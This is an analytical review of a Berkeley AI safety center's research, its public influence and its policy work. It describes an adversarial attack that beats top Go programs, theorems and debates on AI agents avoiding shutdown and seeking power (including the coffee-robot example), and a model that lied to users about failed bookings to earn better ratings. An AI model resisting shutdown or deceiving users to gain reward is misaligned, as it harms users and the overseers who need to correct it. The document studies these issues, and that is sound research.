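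Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, which is a lot for an attack. But people can use the method without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used the method against several other top programs.

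KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. This stopped the original attacker but not a retrained one. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense as it developed, along with two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and the resulting program also lost to ring attacks.

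| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defense | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After the nine-round contest | 65,536 | 42% |
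| After the nine-round contest, new attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defenses had some effect, since most of these win rates are well below 97%. But the attacker in the last row still won with a ring, using less than 5% as much computing as the defender. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Go should be an easy case for defenders, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and anyone can explain to a beginner how to avoid the ring.

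This is some of the best evidence that excellent average performance doesn't make a system reliable against an opponent looking for its mistakes. It also matters for reward learning, because a system that optimizes a learned reward in effect searches for the reward model's mistakes. Wang and his co-authors cautioned that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Nobody has shown that the result changed how a frontier lab trains its models.

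Russell called the Go attack "CHAI research" in his 2023 report, which is only partly right, because people elsewhere did much of the work. Five of the eleven authors gave Berkeley as an affiliation. One of them was Gleave, who trained at the center and managed the project, but he also belonged to FAR AI, a nonprofit lab he had co-founded. Wang, who invented the main search method and ran many of the experiments, was at MIT, and Pelrine was at FAR AI and McGill. Michael Dennis, a student at the center, had found the odd board position that inspired the project, and Russell and his Berkeley colleague Sergey Levine gave "guidance and general feedback". By 2024 the research had left the center completely, and no author on the paper about defenses listed Berkeley as an affiliation.

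### An exam for language models

The center's connection to MMLU is much weaker. The benchmark, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Many came from practice questions for real exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Paid online workers scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts in each subject would score about 89.8%.

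The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 43.9%, while the smaller versions did little better than guessing. The largest version scored 47.4% in college medicine but only 29.9% in elementary mathematics, and could state the order of arithmetic operations but not reliably apply it. Its confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy, with gaps of up to 24 percentage points in some subjects.

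MMLU became a standard test, probably because any lab could run it on any model without special training and get a single score. Google researchers used it in *UL2* (2022) to compare a new model, which scored 39.2%, with older ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported MMLU scores for their models. Researchers also built versions in other languages, such as *TurkishMMLU* (2024).

MMLU can still show that a small model is weak, but it can no longer rank the best ones. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 passed 90% in September 2024, above the estimated score for experts. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions contained errors, so small differences between the top scores mean little.

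Russell listed the paper among the center's publications, but its senior authors, the center affiliates Song and Steinhardt, ran their own groups. The acknowledgments list the National Science Foundation and a separate Open Philanthropy fellowship for Hendrycks, but not the center.

The center had a small, indirect part in MMLU. One of the 57 subjects, on moral scenarios, uses questions from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, an earlier paper by Hendrycks that Critch, the center's research scientist, co-wrote. MMLU would almost certainly have existed without the center's contribution.

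It is also debatable whether MMLU should count as a safety result. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought that models would need to understand law and morality in order to follow human values, and a public measure of ability helps outsiders track progress. But the benchmark also gave labs a target for making their models more capable.

### A theorem about power

The off-switch game rests on the argument that a machine can pursue almost any goal better while it is running. The same argument applies to gathering resources. Skeptics replied that it depends on attributing human instincts to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument a mathematical form that doesn't require such instincts.

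They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front converts the total to an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off is stuck in one state, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can either stay put or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, because it can choose the higher of two random rewards.

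The main theorem is based on counting goals. If an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to those states. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward does best by avoiding shutdown. With 1,000 such states, shutdown is best in only one arrangement in 1,000. Turner and his co-authors proved a general version and applied it to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favor staying alive, whether or not they are related to the normal score.

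Staying on leaves more outcomes open to the agent, and one of them is likely to be the best, so the proof doesn't need to assume that the agent fears death or enjoys power. But "most" here means most arrangements when each counts equally, and designers don't pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this and replied that a good reward function may be hard to write. They also acknowledged that the theorem covers only optimal agents that see everything in a finite world, and that they didn't yet understand when seeking power would take power away from others.

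Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem is too weak to support predictions of catastrophe. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. To predict disaster, one has to show that machines would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic and finds some truth in the idea, but notes that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

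Turner became one of the paper's critics. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast hosted by Daniel Filan, a student at the center, he said that maximizing an objective seemed an unnatural way to think about producing well-behaved AI. He later said that the paper strongly encourages readers to assume, mistakenly, that a trained agent tries to get reward. Reward changes an agent's behavior during training, but the resulting agent may pursue a different goal or no single goal. A theorem about agents that maximize reward perfectly may therefore have little bearing on real ones.

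His 2022 sequel drops the assumptions that agents are optimal and can see their whole environment. It shows that the same tendency appears in any decision-making process that a designer can easily redirect to a different goal, including some trained agents under certain assumptions. Turner thinks this version has a real chance of applying to actual systems, but he was reluctant to publicize it because he thought the usual worries about utility-maximizing machines were subtly misguided. He remains proud of the original mathematics.

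The theorem has been influential among theorists, and Thorstad lists several later results that build on it. The center can claim a share of the credit, but not the largest. Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and his adviser there, Prasad Tadepalli, was a co-author. Two other co-authors, Rohin Shah and Critch, were at the center, and the acknowledgments credit it with supporting them and Turner.

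### Planning inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, investigates whether a trained network plans ahead. It examines the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible moves, but the researchers turned the search off. The network could then choose a move either by recognizing familiar patterns or by working out what would happen next.

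The researchers used difficult puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. The network processes information about each of the 64 squares separately before combining it. This let the researchers replace its internal activity for one square with the activity from a slightly altered position, and measure how much its choice of move changed. Some of the largest effects came from the square where the player would move after the move being chosen. The researchers also found parts of the network that passed information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple program could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

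This is good evidence that a network can learn to look ahead without anyone programming it to. It doesn't show that Leela considers many alternatives the way a search program does, or that it looks ahead in ordinary positions. It shows even less about language models, which learn from text rather than from winning games. But it weakens the argument that neural networks can only match patterns, and it gives researchers a method for testing other networks.

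The center has a strong claim to this work because Jenner was one of its PhD students, several co-authors also worked there, and Russell was the senior author.

### Building better training worlds

Agents often fail outside the environments they were trained in. Most randomly generated training environments are too easy or pointless, while a program designed to make the agent fail can produce impossible ones, such as a maze with no exit.

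Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues, including Russell, Critch and Levine, proposed a solution in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Their method trains three programs together. One builds environments, and the other two, a learner and the builder's ally, try to solve them. The builder's reward is the ally's score minus the learner's. In an empty room both might score 1, and in a maze with no exit both score 0, so the reward is zero either way. If the ally scores 0.9 in a maze and the learner scores 0.2, the reward is 0.7. Training therefore pushes the builder to make mazes that can be solved but that the learner hasn't mastered, and to make them harder as the learner improves.

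The difference in scores estimates the learner's regret, which is how much better it could have done. The researchers proved that if all three programs reach a point where none can gain by changing its strategy alone, the learner's strategy minimizes its worst possible regret, though training may never reach that point. In their experiments, agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random or purely hostile mazes.

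The method started an active line of research. Dennis co-wrote a 2021 follow-up, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, with several researchers from outside Berkeley. The center can take substantial credit for the original paper, since Dennis was its student and Russell and Critch were co-authors. The safety benefit is less clear. An agent that copes with unfamiliar situations is less likely to fail by accident, but it is also more capable, and the method does not improve the goal it pursues.

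### Recommender systems

Recommender systems, such as the social media feeds in Russell's usual example, are closer to the center's agenda.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan, examines the danger that a system rewarded for long-term engagement may do well by changing what users want, so that they become easier to satisfy. Neth raised the same possibility in objecting to the off-switch game. The researchers trained a model on records of past behavior to predict, before a new recommender was deployed, how it would change users' preferences. They then penalized changes outside a range they considered safe. The penalty worked with simulated users. Using it with real users would require someone to decide which changes are acceptable, since people's tastes also change for good reasons.

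Smitha Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's algorithm with real users. They asked each participant about the posts the algorithm selected for them and about the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and participants said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Participants did not prefer the political posts it selected. This supports Russell's basic point that engagement is a poor proxy for what people want. It doesn't confirm his stronger claim that feeds push people towards extremes, because the study measured reactions to posts and not lasting changes in belief.

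The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may have shown people more posts they already agreed with.

Jonathan Stray, a computer scientist and journalist, came to the center as a visiting scholar in 2021, and the center hired him full-time in 2022 to work on recommenders. He and Hadfield-Menell co-wrote a broad review of how to build human values into these systems. Carroll was a PhD student at the center, and Dragan worked on both the preference-shift paper and the Twitter audit. No large platform is publicly known to have adopted the preference-shift penalty, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because companies rarely explain how they rank posts.

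### Why paper counts mislead

Russell credited 54 papers to "CHAI researchers" between July 2020 and December 2021, or 3 a month. In his next report, he counted 32 by "CHAI student researchers" between May 2022 and April 2023, or about 2.7 a month. The two figures measure different things. If the later count leaves out papers that only professors and affiliates wrote, the center's total output may have grown despite the lower rate. The first period was also longer and included two rounds of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, compared with one in the second.

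Both numbers are hard to check against the publication lists. The 2023 report's section on graduate students has only 11 papers, so most of the 32 must appear elsewhere in the report or not at all. The lists also contain duplicates. The Go paper appears twice in 2023, once as a conference paper and once as a preprint, and the preference-shift paper appears under both Russell and the graduate students. A paper on learning from recorded data, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, appears twice in the 2022 report and again in 2023, when a journal published it. Russell doesn't say whether his totals count such papers once.

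Some entries have little to do with the center's supervision or money. Hendrycks was first author of at least four papers on the 2022 list, and Critch co-wrote only one of them. The list also includes an image recognition paper that Cassidy Laidlaw wrote with colleagues at the University of Maryland before he became one of the center's students.

Citations are a worse measure. MMLU has far more of them than any of the center's papers on assistance games, mainly because researchers cite a benchmark whenever they report a score on it. Counting citations would therefore make MMLU look like the center's greatest achievement, though the center had little part in it. Critical citations count too, so Thorstad's criticism of the power-seeking theorem adds to the theorem's total.

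## Human Compatible and its influence on the public, teaching and policy

Most people who know of the center's ideas probably learned of them from Russell's book, lectures or interviews, not from research papers. Viking published *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* in October 2019. Russell told the center's donors that he wanted the book to raise public awareness of the risks without sensationalism, and to begin converting AI researchers to a new way of thinking.

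### The book's argument

People are usually said to act intelligently when they choose actions likely to achieve their own objectives. AI researchers applied this idea to machines but supplied the objectives themselves, an approach Russell calls the standard model. In *If We Succeed* (2022), a shorter statement of the same argument, he points out that control theorists, statisticians and economists do much the same when they minimize a cost function or maximize a payoff that someone has written down.

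The standard model suits chess, where the rules define winning. In other settings, people leave things they care about out of the objective. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food and his family. In one of Russell's modern versions, a climate control system is given the goal of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and chooses to eliminate people to achieve it.

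A weak machine with a bad objective does limited damage, because someone notices and corrects it. A more capable machine can find more extreme ways to meet the objective. It also has a reason to resist correction, since it can't meet the objective if someone switches it off. The argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or hostile.

Russell doesn't expect people to stop building such machines, because the rewards are too large. He calculates that giving everyone on Earth the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile would raise world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, and that the extra income would be worth about $13.5 quadrillion today. He therefore proposes building a different kind of machine, on three principles:

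1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

Assistance games are the mathematical version of these principles. The machine's uncertainty matters because people keep giving it information while it works. Russell counts almost anything people do as information, including requests, inaction and the things they build.

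Russell admits that much is missing from his proposal. The machine needs a realistic model of human error, because someone who blunders at chess doesn't want to lose. People's preferences also change, sometimes because of the machine itself. Even a complete solution wouldn't stop a criminal from removing the safeguards, or stop people from handing so much over to machines that they lose the ability to run their own affairs. The book therefore offers a research program, although the title of its eighth chapter, "Provably Beneficial AI", suggests something closer to a solution.

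Russell also misjudged where the technology was going. In 2022 he thought the field would probably shift within a decade from relying on deep learning back towards systems built on logic and probability. Such systems would have suited his proposal, because engineers could have given them explicit beliefs about human preferences. The leading systems are still large neural networks. Nobody has shown how to build those beliefs into them at scale, so the book's account of the problem is easier to apply to today's AI than its proposed solution.

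### Can a machine be brilliant and have no common sense?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered the book within a month in the New York Times. *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019) argued that Russell's climate machine could not exist. She held that human intelligence is tightly integrated, so emotions, desires and social judgment can't easily be separated from reasoning. A machine with general intelligence would also need common sense and values, which it would acquire by growing up in human society, and nobody could simply insert an objective into it. She admitted that she couldn't prove this.

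Russell had already answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the problems it was causing. IEEE Spectrum published Russell's reply, adapted from the book, as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that the machine might understand those problems perfectly well but would have no reason to care about them if its objective left them out. He wrote that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

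Mitchell repeated her case in a 2022 Quanta Magazine article, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She wrote that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of an intelligence that has no goals of its own until someone supplies them. In her view, researchers must understand intelligence better before they can even define the alignment problem.

Evidence from language models partly supports each side. The models have learned much common sense from human writing, as Mitchell largely expected, and current chatbots can explain why an AI shouldn't address climate change by killing everyone. But a model that understands what people want may still not act on it. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings lied about failed bookings because lying earned better ratings. Mitchell's forecast that general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries"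 looks much less likely to be right than it did in 2019.

Russell and Mitchell disagreed mainly about timing when they debated on a podcast. CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) gives the motion as the pursuit of "true AI" being a major existential risk. According to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium, on whose council Mitchell sat, she said that superintelligence was too far away to be a short-term existential risk, and that surveillance, biased systems and untrustworthy systems deserved attention now. Russell said nobody knew how long a new foundation for AI would take or how much time was left. He compared the situation to an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. People would start work at once, because they couldn't tell in advance how long a solution would take.

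### The coffee robot

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the online argument that followed.

Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the chance of being switched off is 1%, pressing the button raises the chance of coffee from 99% to 100%, so pressing it is the best strategy even if the robot has no survival instinct.

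LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. He said they could add terms to the objective, change it when problems appeared, or build a second machine to stop the first. Zador objected that attacking people is risky. In the coffee example, if pressing the button also carried a 5% chance of retaliation that stopped the robot, the robot would do better not to press it.

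Russell's example shows that a harmless goal can lead to dangerous behavior, but not how often it would. Zador was right that this depends on the robot's other options. The important disagreement is over whether people would notice and correct a bad objective in time.

Both men used Facebook as evidence. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that this proved his point, since Facebook had given a system with billions of users the wrong objective. The example does support Russell's view that people easily choose bad objectives. But Facebook was able to change the objective, which supports LeCun's view that people can replace bad ones, at least when the system can't resist.

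Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who moderated much of the discussion, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

Russell also replied to several other well-known skeptics in the book:

| Skeptic's objection | Russell's reply |
|---|---|
| Andrew Ng: this is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | It is more like moving everyone to Mars with no plan for what they will breathe |
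| Steven Pinker: the safety culture of advanced societies will deal with the risks | Safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail |
| Kevin Kelly: intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing | Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but their survival still depends on people |
| Oren Etzioni: gloomy predictions ignore the benefits | Nuclear accidents cost the industry most of its growth, so unmanaged risks can destroy the benefits too |

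Scott Alexander thought these replies were the book's best feature. In his *Book Review* (2020), he noted that Russell was defending the fairly weak claim that AI may eventually become smarter than people and that this might be worth worrying about. The replies are strong against people who see no problem, but they give little help in deciding whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 50%.

### Too much attention to superintelligence

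*Raging robots, hapless humans* (2019), by David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, was the harshest prominent review of the book. It appeared in *Nature*. In the extracts collected by Book Marks, Leslie praises Russell's account of how people misuse AI today but calls Russell's account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". He thought Russell defined intelligence as skill at reaching goals, then relied on a richer idea of it whenever that definition fell short. Leslie saw the real control problem as restraining the people building AI.

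Russell later conceded part of the point about intelligence, writing in *If We Succeed* that a single scale of intelligence is "completely inapplicable" to machines, which can be excellent at one thing and useless at another. His argument still holds, because it requires only a machine that is good enough at getting its way. He has also moved much closer to Leslie's position on restraining developers, and by October 2026 he was asking governments to require certification before release.

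In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, Dihal (2020) found the book clear and funny but thought too many people were already writing about superintelligence while climate change and unfair algorithms needed attention. Alexander instead criticized the chapter on present-day misuse. He thought it made deepfakes, biased algorithms and radicalizing feeds sound worse than the evidence justified, even though a careful reader could find the qualifications. He suspected this was partly why the book worked, because readers who already believed AI was causing harm could accept that future AI might cause more.

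### Whose preferences?

Many readers asked whose values Russell wanted to put into machines. When Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, raised a version of this question, Russell replied that nobody he knew in the field wanted to install a single set of values. Gardels printed the reply in *Human-Compatible AI*, along with a passage from Russell's book. Russell wants machines to predict what each person would prefer, using billions of separate models if necessary. A machine could then add up everyone's satisfaction. An action that affected only Americans would reflect American preferences, while one that affected both Americans and Chinese people would require a tradeoff, whoever made the decision.

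This answers the charge that Russell wants to impose his own morality, but adding up satisfaction is itself a moral choice. Russell also told Gardels that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious reason for killing them "every time". Simply adding up preferences can't guarantee that, because enough people with strong enough preferences could outweigh one life. He would need to add a rule protecting rights or leave some preferences out of the sum.

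A deeper objection came from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which argued that preferences don't adequately represent human values and shouldn't be the target of alignment. Micah Carroll was one of the center's own PhD students. The paper proposed aligning a machine with standards suited to its role and agreed among the people it affects. For example, a student may prefer a tutor that supplies the answers, but a good tutor follows the standards of teaching.

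Russell could say that the student also has a longer-term preference to learn. But if "preference" covers everything a person would endorse after enough thought, it becomes hard to infer from behavior, and Russell's approach depends much more on the third principle. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* credits Russell's book with recognizing many of the difficulties, including antisocial preferences and preferences that change. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that philosophers increasingly doubt that aligning a machine with preferences also aligns it with values.

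### How many people did it reach?

Neither the publisher nor a major newspaper appears to have released a sales figure for the book. Russell's 2020 report lists reviews or extracts in the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, the Economist and many other outlets, and "best book" awards from the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Daily Telegraph and Forbes. His next report adds translations into Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Turkish and Ukrainian. Publishers pay for translations, so they must have expected readers, but the translations don't show how many people read the book.

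Scholars, including some who reject the preference-based approach, still use *Human Compatible* as a standard statement of it. This is better evidence of the book's intellectual influence than a citation count, which would include brief mentions as well as serious engagement.

Three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, endorsed the book. One of them, Judea Pearl, wrote that it "made me a convert to Russell's concerns". Endorsements are a poor measure of influence because they are meant to sell books, though Pearl's does describe a change of mind. Bengio also endorsed the book, but he became a leading public advocate of AI safety only in 2023, after ChatGPT. The book may have made him more receptive, but the timing suggests that the technology influenced him more.

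People who say *Human Compatible* changed their career are hard to find. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, by a newcomer to the field who had just read the book, calls it one of the most widely circulated books on alignment and raises questions about its approach. This shows that the book was reaching people who were entering the field, but not that they entered because of it.

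Alexander thought the book's main achievement was to make superintelligence sound normal, and he could imagine his mother reading it and agreeing. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made a similar case in 2014, but Bostrom was a philosopher who described strange scenarios, while Russell had written the field's textbook. The book plausibly had this kind of influence, but it is almost impossible to measure.

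### The Reith Lectures

In late 2021 Russell became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series that began in 1948. He gave the four lectures in London, Manchester, Edinburgh and Newcastle, and the BBC broadcast them on Radio 4 and the World Service. A writer for Prospect who attended the first lecture described him as one of the most prominent people in the field calling for AI to be developed safely and responsibly.

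Russell's 2022 report put the audience "in the tens of millions" but cited no source. The two stations together reach tens of millions of people a week, but probably far fewer listened to a lecture. Two of the lectures were mainly about weapons and jobs, so even a regular listener heard only part of the argument about control.

The film *Slaughterbots*, which Russell initiated in 2017 to campaign against autonomous weapons, may have had a larger audience than anything else he has made. In a 2020 report, Russell put its views at more than 75 million, a figure he attributed to Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the film. But the film shows small drones that kill on someone's orders, which is a different problem from a machine with the wrong objective.

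### The textbook

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook Russell writes with Peter Norvig, probably gives the argument its most lasting audience. In his 2020 report, Russell says that almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, and cites a survey in *Nature* that found it was the most widely adopted of roughly 80,000 computer science textbooks.

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* came out in 2020. Earlier editions taught students to build systems that maximize an objective supplied by the designer. The new one drops the assumption that the machine knows the objective, explains the risks of the standard model, and covers assistance games and the off-switch problem. Students can therefore learn the center's main theory in an ordinary AI course, even if they have never heard of the center.

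The Nature survey dates from 2016, before the revision, so it measures the popularity of the older book. The fourth edition runs to more than 1,100 pages, and instructors choose which chapters to teach. Nobody appears to have counted how many instructors include the new material. Most of the book still teaches methods for pursuing a known objective, so many students probably read a warning about the standard model but spend most of the term learning its methods. Russell acknowledged in *If We Succeed* that researchers have yet to rebuild search, planning, reinforcement learning and other areas for uncertain objectives.

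Berkeley's own graduate courses reached far fewer people but had clearer effects. Russell and Dragan taught one on human-compatible AI in spring 2016, and the center's researchers taught related courses in 2018 and 2020. Russell says these courses helped interest Smitha Milli, Jaime Fisac and others in the center's work.

### Recommender systems in the EU AI Act

In May 2023 Russell and his staff made the center's boldest claim of policy influence, writing that his involvement had been "instrumental" in getting recommender systems classified as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. That classification requires companies to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight.

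The claim was partly true when they wrote it. That month, two committees of the European Parliament had voted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the high-risk list, and the full Parliament adopted this position in June. But after negotiations with the member states, the final law of 2024 left these systems out. Its high-risk list covers areas such as hiring, education, policing and border control. It also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but not ordinary social media feeds. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, regulates the feeds of large platforms, and lawmakers had agreed on it before the Parliament's vote.

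Russell's part in the Parliament's position is also uncertain. The report mentions "multiple calls" with members of Parliament and Commission negotiators, but no lawmaker seems to have publicly credited him with the change. European politicians had worried about social media for years, and many others were lobbying them about it. He may have helped, but the description of his role as "instrumental" comes from the center itself, and the change was later dropped.

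Russell's part in a less conspicuous change is better documented. In early 2023 he met several times with officials of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, to revise its definition of AI. The old definition referred to "human-defined objectives". The new one, from November 2023, refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", and Russell co-wrote the OECD's explanation of the change. The same phrase became law in the final AI Act. The change fits his long-standing point that a system may pursue an objective nobody wrote down, but many governments had to agree on the wording, so he can't claim it as his own.

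### Washington and the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell was among its best-known signatories and defended it on CNN, on US public radio and in the Guardian. None of the leading labs paused in response. The letter helped make extreme risks from AI a mainstream news story, but Russell was one of more than 30,000 signatories, including Elon Musk, and ChatGPT had already made the public curious about AI. Russell had served on the institute's advisory board, so he would very likely have signed the letter even without CHAI.

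He testified to a US Senate subcommittee that July, alongside Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Russell called for a regulator, a right for people to know when they are dealing with a machine, and the removal from the market of systems that break the rules. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed an independent body to license advanced AI. Their proposal resembled what Russell wanted, but OpenAI's Sam Altman had already suggested a licensing agency to the same subcommittee in May. Congress didn't pass the proposal.

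The opening summary of the center's 2023 report names Charles Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, among the members of Congress with whom Russell engaged, but the detailed list of meetings records only one with Schumer's staff. The list also includes meetings at 10 Downing Street and with officials in France and Singapore. These meetings show that governments wanted his advice, but not whether they followed it.

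### The Supreme Court brief

Jonathan Stray, the center's researcher on recommender systems, co-wrote a brief in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks had sued Google because YouTube recommended Islamic State videos. The Supreme Court had agreed to consider whether Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, also covers recommendations.

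Stray worked on the brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology, Brandie Nonnecke of another Berkeley center, and other scholars. They argued that a platform's liability should depend on whether it contributed to harm, not on the kind of algorithm it used. They feared that a rule against certain algorithms would discourage companies from inventing better ones.

According to the 2023 report, the brief was cited at oral argument. In May 2023 the Court declined to rule on Section 230, because the family's case seemed likely to fail under a different law whatever Section 230 meant. The report is therefore wrong that the Court "ultimately agreed" that making platforms liable for users' speech was the wrong approach. The outcome was compatible with what Stray and his colleagues wanted, but nothing in the decision shows that they influenced it.

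### An association for the field

Russell is also president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit that tries to bring together researchers who study long-term safety and those who study present-day harms. Critics such as Dihal and Mitchell had complained that the first group drew attention away from the second. The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a summit of world leaders on AI, and its second at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in February 2026.

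Mark Nitzberg, the center's executive director, helped launch the association, so the center shares some of the credit for it with Russell. The association has brought together prominent people from both groups, but two conferences are too few to show whether it can change what governments or companies do.

### What the center added

Russell was raising these questions long before the center opened. The first edition of his textbook, from 1995, ended with the question of what would happen if AI succeeded, and the third edition covered the danger of human extinction years before the center's launch. Dihal's review of *Human Compatible* mentioned his "decades of public advocacy". Russell co-chaired a major conference on beneficial AI in 2015, and his first course on human-compatible AI began months before the center launched.

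The BBC, the Senate and most journalists wanted Russell because of his textbook, and he would probably have received most of these invitations without CHAI. He could also have found money to write elsewhere. In 2019 he won an Andrew Carnegie Fellowship, which CHAI noted normally leads to a book or major study. *Human Compatible* was already available for pre-order at about that time, so the fellowship doesn't explain the book, but it shows that his writing didn't depend on the center's donors.

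The center's contribution is easier to see in what Russell said. Alexander describes the book's two chapters on solutions as a report on the work of Russell's lab, and without that work the book would have explained the problem but offered much less of a solution. However, researchers already at Berkeley published the founding paper on assistance games two months before the center launched. Without the center, Russell would probably have written a similar book with a thinner technical section, and perhaps later. The revised textbook would have lost more, because it also draws on the papers that followed the founding one.

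The center can take more credit for work that didn't depend on Russell's fame. It employed Stray, and in 2022 it hired a full-time policy fellow, Brian Judge. It also helped with a second popular book, *The Alignment Problem* (2020), which won a National Academies award for science communication. Brian Christian, the center affiliate who wrote it, had attended its seminars and workshops since 2017, and Russell, Rohin Shah and Rachel Freedman gave him detailed technical comments. Christian was already a successful science writer and might well have chosen the subject anyway, but the center gave him several years of access to people working on it.

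## Where the PhD students went

Open Philanthropy hoped the center would get more people working on AI safety, and the center trained its PhD students for longer than it trained anyone else. In 2020 Russell told donors that each student had advice from the faculty, two weekly seminars (one technical, one interdisciplinary), the center's own graduate courses and a chance to supervise interns. The students valued the informal parts of their training even more, such as mentoring one another and working alongside the rest of the Berkeley AI Research Lab.

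CHAI's staff list included sixteen former PhD students in September 2026. The table also includes Andrea Bajcsy and Paria Rashidinejad, whom Russell counted as recent graduates in 2023.

| Name | Years as a PhD student | First job | Latest known job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Professor, Stanford | Professor, Stanford |
| Jaime Fisac | 2013–2018 | Waymo | Professor, Princeton |
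| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Facebook (planned, one year) | Professor, MIT |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | DeepMind | Head of AGI safety and alignment, Google DeepMind |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Cruise | Cruise |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Postdoc, Cornell Tech | Chief executive, Hortus AI |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Postdoc, Stanford | Head of community, FAR AI |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Postdoc | Research scientist, Meta |
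| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Center for AI Safety | Director, Center for AI Safety |
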